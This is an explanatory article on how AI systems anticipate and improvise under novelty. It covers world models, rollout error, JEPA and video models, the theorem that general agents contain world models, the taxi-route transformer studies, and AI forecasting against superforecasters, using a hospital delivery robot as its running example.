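# Anticipation and improvisation under novelty in AI systems

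## What anticipation and improvisation mean for a machine

Anticipation and improvisation let an agent, meaning anything that takes in observations and acts on them, cope with events its instructions don't cover. Anticipation means acting now on a representation of what may happen later, including events nobody has asked about. For example, a driver slows before a blind bend because a tractor might be behind it. Improvisation means reaching a goal with the means at hand after the known plan has become unavailable, and working out a new plan while acting. A cook improvises when the oven breaks halfway through a roast and she slices the meat and finishes it in a pan. People do both daily, but many researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) systems do both badly, and they disagree about whether this weakness will hold back further progress.

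### Training, policy and world model

Most current AI systems get their abilities from training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model in small steps until its outputs fit many examples or earn high scores on practice tasks. A system that acts also has a policy, which is the learned or programmed rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. A thermostat, for example, has a one-line programmed policy. Some systems also have a world model, a part that predicts how the surroundings will change, usually given an action. A rollout is a chain of these predictions in which each predicted state is the starting point for the next.

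An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from a model's training data in a way that matters for the model's output. *AI Autonomy* (2022) gives a narrower definition for programs that sort inputs into classes, counting only inputs that belong to none of the training classes. A tiger would be out-of-distribution for a program trained only on cats and dogs. Under the broader definition, a cat photographed at dusk would be too, if the poor light changes the program's answer.

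AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, shows how these parts combine. Rovatsos's *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence* recounts that AlphaGo's designers trained it on 30 million positions from human experts' games to predict human moves, then had it play millions of games against itself. During a match, it compares moves by estimating the quality of the positions likely to follow. The designers also looked ahead when they built it, assuming that the expert games were representative, that self-play would reach most situations likely to occur in a real game, and that every move would have exactly the effect the rules specify. These assumptions limit what the program can consider. They suit Go unusually well because it has fixed rules and no element of chance.

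### Anticipation and forecasting

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) gave an early statement of the idea that a thinking creature runs a model ahead of events. He proposed that thought translates outside events into symbols, infers further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events, as when an engineer builds a bridge to a design. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. The model need not look like what it represents. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, does not resemble the sea, but it combines oscillations so that the result closely follows the water level. Craik also held that any such model must break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates. An article in Mint in April 2026 traced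 the world models of present-day AI to Craik's book.

The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen wrote in *Anticipatory Systems* (drafted in 1979; second edition, posthumous, 2012) that an anticipatory system is, strictly speaking, one whose present change of state depends on future circumstances, and that science had excluded such systems because the future cannot cause the present. Rosen's solution was to give the system an internal model that makes predictions. A system that acts on these predictions behaves much as if the future were affecting it, but the predictions exist now, so every cause is still in the present or the past. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, a later exposition of the theory, also finds no violation of causality. Rosen deliberately left aside whether the model is good, so an agent that acts on a false prediction still anticipates, though badly.

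Rovatsos reports that advocates of purely reactive systems, which respond to present input without looking ahead, claimed that intelligence requires no explicit predictive model. Other researchers, Rovatsos adds, doubt that a machine could search a realistic model thoroughly enough to base decisions on it. A reactive machine can do well, provided its designer has anticipated the situations it will face.

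Forecasting means assigning a probability to an answer to a question that somebody has already asked. For example, a forecaster asked whether a hospital's lift will fail this week might say there is a four per cent chance. Even an excellent forecast may change nothing, and there would be no forecast if nobody had thought to ask the question. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) makes a related distinction between prediction, which can yield one likely outcome for certain systems, and foresight, which involves exploring a range of possible futures, including unexpected ones, and judging which are desirable.

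Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer (2019), in *Anticipatory Thinking*, describe a toy example of anticipation in which an agent must cross a grid to reach a beacon while a west wind-drift of five squares threatens to push it into sandpits. The procedure starts by looking for weak points in a finished plan. One is the agent's ability to move, which all eight steps require and only the initial state secures. The procedure then searches the agent's model for events that would remove this ability and finds the wind, which could do so at four points on the route. Finally, it adds actions to reduce the harm, in this case buying and packing a grappling hook. With the hook, escaping a pit takes one action instead of the three needed to dig out. If buying and packing take one action each, the hook breaks even the first time the wind traps the agent and saves actions from the second time on.

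Nobody asked the agent about wind, and the outcome can't show whether the hook was a good idea, since the wind may never blow. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer therefore score the potential benefit of the added actions, regardless of what actually happens. Their measure multiplies the share of identified threats that the added actions address by one minus the ratio of added actions to the total impact of those threats. If the hook adds two actions and covers all four gusts, each of which would otherwise waste two actions, the score is 4/4 × (1 − 2/8), or 0.75. However, the measure doesn't count threats that are missing from the agent's model.

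### Improvisation, chance and fallback

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two kinds of navigator. The European plots a course and follows it throughout the voyage; if something unexpected happens, he must change the plan before he can respond. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with an objective and steers by wind, waves, current, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that all purposeful action, however carefully planned, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's.

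Plans still have a role on this account, but a smaller one than AI designers had given them. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will also see the terrain itself. Her case study was a large photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that a user's actions follow from a plan. The system worked only to the extent that users' circumstances matched those the designers had provided for. Some twenty years later, in the second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman maintained that her argument still held because instructions depend on actions that they cannot fully specify. Vera and Simon disputed the wider school of "situated action", which they described as denying that intelligent systems work fundamentally by manipulating symbols. The definition of improvisation does not depend on who was right,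 since a program that manipulates symbols improvises if it works out a new way to the goal while acting.

Random trial is something else. A fly that bumps against a window until it finds the gap has reached its goal with the means at hand, but it has worked nothing out. Chance does have a part in improvisation, as performers readily admit. Hu (2025), in *On Improvisation and Open-Endedness*, interviewed six improvisers from music and dance, each with at least ten years' experience, and several valued the happy accident. They put at least as much weight on continuous attention to partners and surroundings, and on the skill of turning an awkward move into the start of the next one. (Performers use the word more broadly than engineers need to, since a jazz solo does not begin with the failure of a plan.)

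An agent that follows a prepared fallback is not improvising. Suchman describes Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's "scripts", which are stored sequences of actions for typical situations, such as a meal in a restaurant, along with common obstacles and their remedies. A machine that retrieves one of these remedies may behave sensibly, but the programmer worked out the remedy in advance. Because this can look identical to improvisation from the outside, one has to know what the system contained before the trouble began to tell them apart.

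### Novelty and rarity

Novelty is relative to a system. A feature of a situation is novel if that system's experience and design did not cover it. *NovelCraft* (2022) distinguishes novelties, which require an agent to revise its model, from outliers, which are rare events that the model already accounts for. A royal flush, for example, is rare but not novel to a poker player, because the rules the player knows already cover it.

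Researchers have proposed elaborate formal classifications of novelty. For example, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) compares states of the world with everything in an agent's recorded experience. A coarser scale sorts novelties by how much of the agent's model has to change. A wheeled robot that carries medicines from a hospital's ground-floor pharmacy to a ward on the fourth floor can serve as an example.

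- A new instance of a known kind. The robot meets a make of bed that is not in its data. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) allows that such an instance may still belong to an existing class, and if the robot classifies it as a bed, its model can stay as it is.
- A new combination of known things. A bed, a visitor's pushchair and a wet-floor sign together close off a corridor. Every item is familiar and behaves as usual, but the robot has to work out what the arrangement implies.
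- A changed rule or a new kind of thing. The lift now answers only to a staff badge. Part of the model has become false, and no rearrangement of old knowledge will supply the missing piece.

Definitions of novelty vary. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses the word only for lasting changes in what an agent observes or in how its environment responds, and calls a one-time departure an anomaly. By this definition, the blocked corridor would not count as a novelty because it is clear again in ten minutes.

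### The robot and the broken lift

One evening the lift is out of order. The robot plans its route with a standard search, which takes a list of places and the links between them and assumes that every link, including the lift, works as listed. The plan is therefore valid in the robot's model but fails in the building, which *RAPid-Learn* (2022) calls an execution impasse. The breakdown is new to this robot because its designers did not list "lift out of service" as a possible state. If they had, with the east-wing lift as a substitute, the same breakdown would have been a rare event with a fallback.

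The robot could have anticipated some of the trouble. Every delivery above the ground floor depends on the same lift, which is the sort of weak point the grid agent's procedure is designed to find, and the lift's doors had been closing more slowly all week. The robot could have queried the lift before loading, left earlier, or kept enough charge for a detour. None of these precautions required an estimate of the probability of a breakdown.

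The robot took no precautions and now stands in front of closed lift doors. For the first minute, a dead lift and a busy one look the same. The robot must notice when the wait no longer fits its model's predictions, or it will keep calling the lift all night. Then it has to find out what has changed. It can call again, or drive to the east wing to see whether the lift there responds. Both are exploration, which means acting to learn how an environment works rather than to reach the goal at once. Suppose the east lift runs but opens only for a badge.

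Replanning is making a new plan from the present state after the old one has failed or lost its basis. By now the robot has left the pharmacy, its battery is lower, and the medicine has been out of the refrigerator for twelve minutes. The robot can compare the remaining routes using rollouts through its world model, but this will not help much if its list of means is too short. It may then have to use what is around it. An affordance is a use that an object's physical properties make possible for a given agent. Stairs, for example, are a way up for a porter but not for a robot on wheels. An insulated meal trolley in the corridor could keep the medicine cool, though it wasn't put there for that, and a nurse on her way to the east lift has a badge.

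The robot then has to make a decision for which nobody has reliable odds. The repair may take five minutes or last until morning. The robot can wait, try the east wing and risk being stranded there, or call the pharmacy and ask. How long it can safely delay depends on what is in the box. Afterwards, it should remember that the east lift needs a badge without forgetting the normal route. This is called continual learning, which means retaining new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones.

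Better anticipation would have spared the robot most of this work, but it could not remove the need to improvise altogether. *NovPhy* (2023) points out that developers can predict some novel situations but not others, so they cannot build every one into the agent. Precautions also use time or other resources even when the danger never comes, and a robot that tried to prepare for everything would never get to its task. It therefore has to improvise when it meets a situation it has not prepared for. Improvising itself depends on foresight, because the robot must predict what would follow from choosing the meal trolley or the nurse, and it would have more options if it had kept some charge in reserve.

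### What it takes to show a gap

A capability gap is a task or ability on which current systems perform measurably worse than people. One stranded robot is not enough to establish a gap. Showing a gap requires a task with a stated goal and a way to score attempts, such as "gets the medicine to the ward within half an hour, still cold" rather than "copes well". It also requires a human baseline, meaning results from people on the same task, because observers easily overestimate how well people would have done. For example, a porter on his first night might also have waited twenty minutes at the lift.

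People disagree most about whether the comparison is fair. A porter who has worked in the building for ten years has experience, hands and a badge that the robot lacks. The robot may have advantages too, such as a perfect floor plan. Its performance can also be improved or worsened by the harness, the software that feeds observations to the model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. If the model never receives the camera image of the "out of order" sign, the robot's failure to respond to the sign is not a failure of the model to understand it.

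Successes need as much scrutiny as failures, because developers may have prepared the system for the situation. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes the ability to handle situations new to the system from the ability to handle those new to both the system and its developer. If a robot switches smoothly to the east lift because its developers foresaw the breakdown and programmed the switch, it has not shown the second ability. Even a carefully measured gap describes only the systems tested, as they were at the time, and a separate argument is needed to show that it will limit later systems.

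## Predicting what an action will lead to

The hospital robot uses its world model to predict the results of waiting at the main lift and of driving to the east wing, so that it can choose between them. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, credit an early formulation of the idea to Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

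### From observation to action

A system that plans with a world model repeats a loop.

1. It encodes its observations as a state, a compact description meant to hold whatever matters for predicting what comes next. One camera image is often not enough to tell a dead lift from a busy one, so the encoder may need the whole history of observations and actions.
2. It predicts the next state from the present state and a candidate action. The usual notation is p(s′|s,a), the probability of next state s′ given state s and action a. Many models also predict a reward.
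3. It chains such predictions into a rollout for each of many sequences of actions.
4. It scores each rollout, for example by how close the last state comes to the goal.
5. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes what really happened, and starts again.

Suppose the robot's model gives a 90 per cent chance that the main lift comes at once and the robot reaches the ward in 4 minutes, and a 10 per cent chance of a long wait that makes the trip 13 minutes. The average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 13 = 4.9 minutes. The east lift reliably takes 6 minutes, so the robot goes to the main lift. At visiting time, the chance of a prompt lift might drop to 70 per cent. The average then rises to 6.7 minutes, so the robot uses the same calculation to choose the east lift, although nobody wrote a rule about visiting time. However, the model has no state for a breakdown, so more rollouts won't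 reveal one.

A system can also use its world model to practise. Zidan and colleagues write that Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents entirely inside simulations generated by a learned model. The Dreamer series of agents, whose third version, DreamerV3, appeared in Nature in 2025, develops this approach. According to Zidan and colleagues, these agents learned complex behaviour wholly from imagined rollouts in abstract states, and the series progressed from simple control tasks to diverse domains with a single algorithmic framework. An agent trained this way can act quickly because it looked ahead during training. But its policy suits the environment as the model represented it then, so a change in the real environment makes some of that practice useless.

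The model does not have to describe everything. Unlike the earlier AlphaGo, DeepMind's MuZero was not given the rules of its games. It learned a model that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning, and still reached superhuman performance in several domains.

### How errors build up

If each one-step prediction is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that every step in a rollout is right falls to about 0.5 after 69 steps and about 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100. Raising one-step accuracy to 0.999 raises the 100-step figure to about 0.90.

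Real errors are not independent, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. If a predicted state is slightly wrong, it may resemble nothing in the training data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, describe this as a well-known weakness of models that generate a sequence one step at a time. The problem is worse when the output is a continuous number, because the number can drift without limit. If the model has to choose from a fixed list of values, each choice moves the prediction to a permitted value and removes some of the error. Adding noise to the training sequences also helps, because the model learns to continue sensibly from a slightly wrong position.

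However, most decisions don't require a model to be wholly right. If a robot's model misplaces a chair in a corridor the robot will never use, the error does no harm.

Frequent observation helps because it replaces a predicted state with a measured one. If the robot looks around after every ten steps, it never relies on a chain of more than ten predictions, and a ten-step chain is entirely right about 90 per cent of the time. The model is no more accurate, so the chance that all 100 predictions are right is still 37 per cent, but an error at step 7 now lasts only until step 10 instead of affecting the remaining 93 steps.

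Observation takes time, though, and it comes too late if the first action can't be undone. Once a robot has driven into a lift and the doors have closed, it can't back out, whatever the lift does next. Observing more often also doesn't help with decisions that depend on the distant future, such as whether to leave now or after the evening shift change.

### Generated video

The most literal world models predict the images a camera would record. Zidan and colleagues list OpenAI's Sora, DeepMind's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos among the large systems that people have presented as simulators of this general kind. One attraction of this design is that a person can watch the predicted future and judge it.

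A video can be convincing without being useful. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that most video generators prioritize photorealism. A generator designed for realism has to draw the floor tiles and the reflections in the lift door, which don't affect the robot's decision, and may still get wrong whether the door is locked. Zidan and colleagues report that Sora set off a debate about whether such generators are world models.

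Generating all this detail also takes time. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning by video generation takes about 4 minutes per action, while a comparable system that plans in abstract states takes about 16 seconds. At those rates, planning a task of 20 actions would take about 80 minutes with video generation and a little over five minutes with abstract states.

### Abstract states

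In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture for autonomous machines with a world model at its centre. As Zidan and colleagues summarise it, the model should fill in missing information about the present state of the world and predict plausible future states for imagined sequences of actions. LeCun wanted it to make these predictions in an abstract space instead of pixel by pixel, and he called the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

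The video version, V-JEPA, trains on videos with some patches hidden. An encoder turns the video into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the numbers that stand for the hidden patches. Training measures the error between the predicted numbers and the encoder's numbers for those patches, so the model can ignore a flickering ceiling lamp if the flicker carries no information about anything else.

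Because the encoder is free to ignore things, it could end up producing the same numbers for every video. The predictor would then always be right, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this representation collapse. *Robotic Video World Models* describes JEPA models as more robust against it than earlier approaches, but not immune.

The original predictor is also limited to one answer for each input, so it cannot represent both possibilities when a lift door may open or stay shut. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a variant that predicts a range of possible futures, but its developers have so far tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

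V-JEPA 2, released by Meta in 2025, applies the design to a real robot. Its encoder has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of internet video. The developers then used 62 hours of unlabelled robot data to train a predictor that takes actions into account. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, could manipulate objects with a Franka robot arm, although it had no data from that particular arm, no training on the task and no reward signal.

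*Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes a system that plans by sampling sequences of actions, running each one through the predictor, and scoring the result by its distance from the goal in abstract space. Somebody has to supply the goal as an image of the desired outcome. This works for a cup on a shelf, but not as well for keeping medicine cold, because temperature is hard to show in a picture.

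Later work has extended this approach. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) cites a version 2.1 of V-JEPA. *RoboJEPA* (October 2026) keeps the V-JEPA encoder fixed but replaces the small robot data set with a large mixture of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Its developers warn against comparing it directly with V-JEPA 2-AC because the training data differ so much. Even if the extra data improved results, the predictor might have learned more general rules, or it might simply meet fewer situations that its data did not cover.

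### Text states

A language model can serve as a world model wherever the consequences of an action appear as text, such as the output of a computer program. An AI research agent writes a program that trains another model, runs it, reads the output and revises the program. Running the program takes most of the time. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 497,056 logged programs and their results. Given a new program and a description of the data, the model predicts the terminal output, including error messages and scores, without running the program.

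Ko and colleagues tested a small model on 1,700 programs kept out of its training. Its predicted output matched the real output 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for the better of two much larger language models that were only prompted. Much of this gap comes from the small model's familiarity with the tasks. When predicting the score a program would achieve, the small model came within 5 per cent of the true score on 78.1 per cent of programs, and the better large model did so on 18.6 per cent. A baseline that used no model and copied the usual result for the same task from the training records did so on 55.2 per cent.

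Ko and colleagues deliberately took all the test programs from the same 17 tasks as the training programs. They treat the task as the environment and each new program as an action in it, so the experiment measures how well the results of new actions can be predicted in a known environment. A new kind of task would be a much harder test.

Ko and colleagues also worked out when the agent should run a program instead of relying on a prediction of its result. Their model first outputs the type of error it predicts, or none, and the probability of that output serves as a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the agent runs the program. The threshold depends on how long the run is likely to take, since a faulty program usually crashes within seconds, while a sound one may train for hours. The agent also runs any program with a new best predicted score, because it must not submit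 work based only on a prediction. The agent's average result was up to 22.1 per cent higher with this kind of world model guiding the search than without one.

Bad predictions can be worse for an agent than none. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent no predictions, noisy ones or perfect ones, and counted how often its actions agreed with a teacher's. Agreement was highest with perfect predictions and lowest with noisy ones.

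Their system, WorldEvolver, therefore withholds low-confidence predictions. It plays text games about household chores and science experiments, and learns from its mistakes without changing the underlying model. After each action, it breaks the predicted and observed text into simple facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge". Where the two sets differ, a language model writes a rule for future predictions, and later evidence raises or lowers the rule's score. A separate memory stores what happened after earlier actions, so the system can look up similar cases.

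WorldEvolver predicted more accurately than its competitors with all three language models that Zhang and colleagues tried. However, its confidence measure averages the probabilities that the model gives to the words of its own prediction, so a fluent but false prediction can score highly. This is most likely to matter in an unfamiliar situation, where a habitual phrase may describe what usually happens instead of what is about to happen.

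The same language model can both predict and act. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, had a model design molecules and predict five properties of each before an outside program evaluated it. Training rewarded accurate predictions as well as good molecules. Within a limit of 3,000 molecules, the best design scored 4.385 on average, against 4.214 for the strongest competing method, but each method's results varied enough to make this lead uncertain. Li and colleagues also reviewed earlier tests and concluded that language models can predict well over short horizons but are less reliable over long ones.

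### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it. The theorem is a response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who defended reactive machines in 1991 by claiming that "the world is its own best model".

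The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, each of them reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state, and the probabilities p(s′|s,a) never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the lift, then reach the ward", and the number of subgoals is its depth. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth n, in the sense that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is the failure rate. Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can then work out an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

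√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a lift comes when called. They ask the agent to turn left or right and then call the lift 100 times. Turning left succeeds if the lift comes at most k times, and turning right succeeds if it comes more than k times. A competent agent picks the direction more likely to succeed. If it turns right for every k up to 91 and left from 92 onwards, they can infer, without looking inside the agent, that the lift comes about 92 times in 100.

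For a transition with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at a depth of 51 and about 0.05 at a depth of 201. An agent that can handle longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only the immediate result of its next action need not have a model at all.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the error at depth 51 can be almost seven times as large as the probability. Richens and colleagues therefore note that an imperfect agent may never need to learn some unlikely transitions. This matters for anticipation because many precautions are meant for unlikely events.

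Real agents do not meet the conditions exactly, so Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents that violated them. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state. For agents that choose partly at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half and gives a looser estimate.

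Both versions assume fixed transition rules, so neither establishes what happens when the environment changes. If the hospital's lift came 92 times in 100 and then broke down, an agent's perfect model of the working lift would become false. The theorem does not imply that the agent would notice the change or learn the new rules quickly.

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Suppose a lamp beside the lift is lit whenever the doors are unlocked. While the bulb works, the robot can plan well knowing only that the two go together. Once the bulb burns out, it also needs to know whether the lamp circuit releases the lock or the lock switches on the lamp, because that determines whether the doors can still unlock. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to a large enough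 set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

The theorem also proves that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The difference between having a model and using it turned out to be important in later tests.

### Good predictions from a poor map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether good predictions are a sign of a good underlying model. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They could then compare what the transformers had learned with the real street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links. One transformer was trained only on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with some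 variation, and a third on random walks.

All three did very well by the usual measure, since nearly 100 per cent of their predicted next turns were legal. Vafa and colleagues point out that such a score can mean little. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full.

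They devised a stricter test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same corner and have the same destination. The random-walk transformer passed about half the time, and the shortest-route transformer about a tenth of the time. When they drew the map implied by the random-walk transformer's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a control, they added errors to true routes at the same rate as the transformer's errors, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

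The weakness showed up when Vafa and colleagues added detours. When they forced a different turn at 1 per cent of steps, the share of the shortest-route transformer's routes that were valid fell from 99 per cent to about two-thirds. At 10 per cent of steps, it fell below a tenth. The random-walk transformer did far better, but it also failed often when detours came at three-quarters of steps. They found similar incoherence in the general language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that fully specified who sat where, but when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements each set allowed.

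Later work has changed the interpretation of the taxi result. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that making the transformer deeper greatly improves its performance on the same task. In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the original random-walk transformer. From its internal activity they could read off the current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They could also edit this activity to make the transformer behave as if the taxi were somewhere else, which is evidence that it uses the map.

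The failure is in tracking the taxi's position on the map. The transformer stores its thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. On long rides far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can override it and produce an illegal turn. Such states made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test. Many of these position errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, and the transformer can recover the correct position from the preceding steps. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success under detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

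The original verdict is better supported for the shortest-route transformer. The same method recovered only 12.7 per cent of its intersections and 23.5 per cent of its street connections, and no rides succeeded under the detour test. This is probably because the shortest routes it was trained on contain no information about what to do after leaving one, whereas random walks include wrong turns and ways back from them. Developers who train a system only on flawless examples may be depriving it of the experience it would need to improvise.

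Vafa and other colleagues asked a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They repeatedly fitted a trained model to small artificial data sets and examined what kinds of rule it tended to learn. If a transformer that predicts planetary orbits had learned Newton's mechanics, it should favour Newtonian rules. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the transformer predicted the orbits very accurately, but gravitational force did not appear in its internal representations, even after training on 20 billion tokens (the units into which such a model divides its data).

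Liu and colleagues traced the failure to design choices. The original set-up divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. Without a good representation of distance, the transformer could hardly learn a force law that depends on it. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training sequences to keep errors from building up.

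The transformer then learned to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue the curve, much as Kepler described the orbits. It formed a representation of the force, as in Newton's theory, only when Liu and colleagues restricted it to the most recent positions. In Newton's mechanics, the present position and the one just before it are enough to calculate the next if the time step is short.

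These are small transformers, each trained from scratch on one narrow kind of data, so their failures and repairs don't carry over directly to a general language model. But they show why accurate predictions can be a poor guide to how well a system will handle change. Suppose a collision knocks the planet onto a new orbit. A model that fits one ellipse to the whole history now has points from two ellipses, and its predictions will be wrong for some time. A model that calculates the force from the last two positions would recover once both positions came after the collision.

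## Foreseeing events before anyone asks about them

A world model can predict what follows from an action or event once a system has chosen to examine it. Anticipation also includes making that choice. A forecaster asked whether the hospital lift will fail only has to give a probability, but an agent that anticipates has to think of the possible failure without being asked, judge whether it deserves attention, and prepare for it.

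### Representation, generation and evaluation

Psychologists use the term anticipatory thinking for deliberately exploring a wide range of relevant futures to avoid surprise. Toyota Research Institute's *Anticipatory thinking in design* (2023) lists representation, generation and evaluation as three challenges for any computer system that attempts it. According to the paper, the AI techniques available at the time offered some methods for meeting these challenges but fell significantly short.

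Representation is the way a system describes its situation and its plans. A robot whose model contains the lift only as a link between two floors cannot represent a stuck lift. The form of the plan matters too. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer's grid-crossing agent stores its plan as steps joined by causal links. Each link records a condition that one step makes true and a later step needs. Suppose a nurse unlocks the ward door at 6:00 and the robot is due to go through it at 6:30. The link between these steps is "door unlocked", and anything that could lock the door before 6:30 threatens the plan. A bare list of movements, such as "forward, forward, left", would not show that the robot depends on the nurse unlocking the door.

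Generation means producing possibilities to consider. The grid agent searches backwards from a condition the plan needs to events that would remove that condition. This saves it from listing every possible future, but it can find only events that are already in the model.

In *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023) discuss events that nobody has listed in advance. They compare the AI systems of the time to home insurers, who deal with a short, stable list of dangers, such as fire and flood, and have plenty of records for calculating premiums. A self-driving car faces a growing number of dangers that have no records, and machine learning is poorly suited to them because it needs repeated examples. One of their ideas is to generate unusual scenes from ordinary objects, such as a road sign lying on the ground or a set of traffic lights on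 the back of a lorry. A car's vision system may identify the lorry and the lights correctly, but the car may still brake on a motorway because it treats the lights as a signal.

Evaluation is needed because recombination produces far too many possibilities. A robot that depends on 50 things that could each fail has 1,225 possible pairs of failures, most of them harmless or absurd. Rare events can still deserve attention if they would do enough damage. If a lift breakdown happens on one trip in 500 and ruins medicine worth £2,000, the average loss is £4 a trip, so a cool pack that costs £1 a trip and prevents the loss is worth carrying. *The Anticipatory Paradigm* (2023) treats these unlikely but damaging risks as the central case for anticipatory thinking.

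### How forecasts are scored

Forecasting has a simpler standard of success, the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

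The score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster answers p, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only when the forecaster gives the true probability. The remainder, q(1 − q), depends only on the event, so it is part of even a perfect forecaster's expected score. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for an event with a 95 per cent chance. Two forecasters' raw scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions or questions of equal difficulty.

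The same formula shows why a good Brier score is weak evidence of foresight about rare dangers. For an event with a 1 per cent chance, a forecaster who answers 0.01 scores 0.0099 on average, and one who answers 0 scores 0.0100. The scores are nearly identical, although only the first forecaster has a reason to take precautions.

### AI forecasters against people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have been markedly more accurate than most. The test generates its dataset questions by applying templates to data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes its market questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events.

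In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system, the highest ranked, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time, so the result is compatible with equal accuracy but does not prove it. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

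The change was quick. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had reported Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how those forecasters would have done on later questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally work in teams, which do better.

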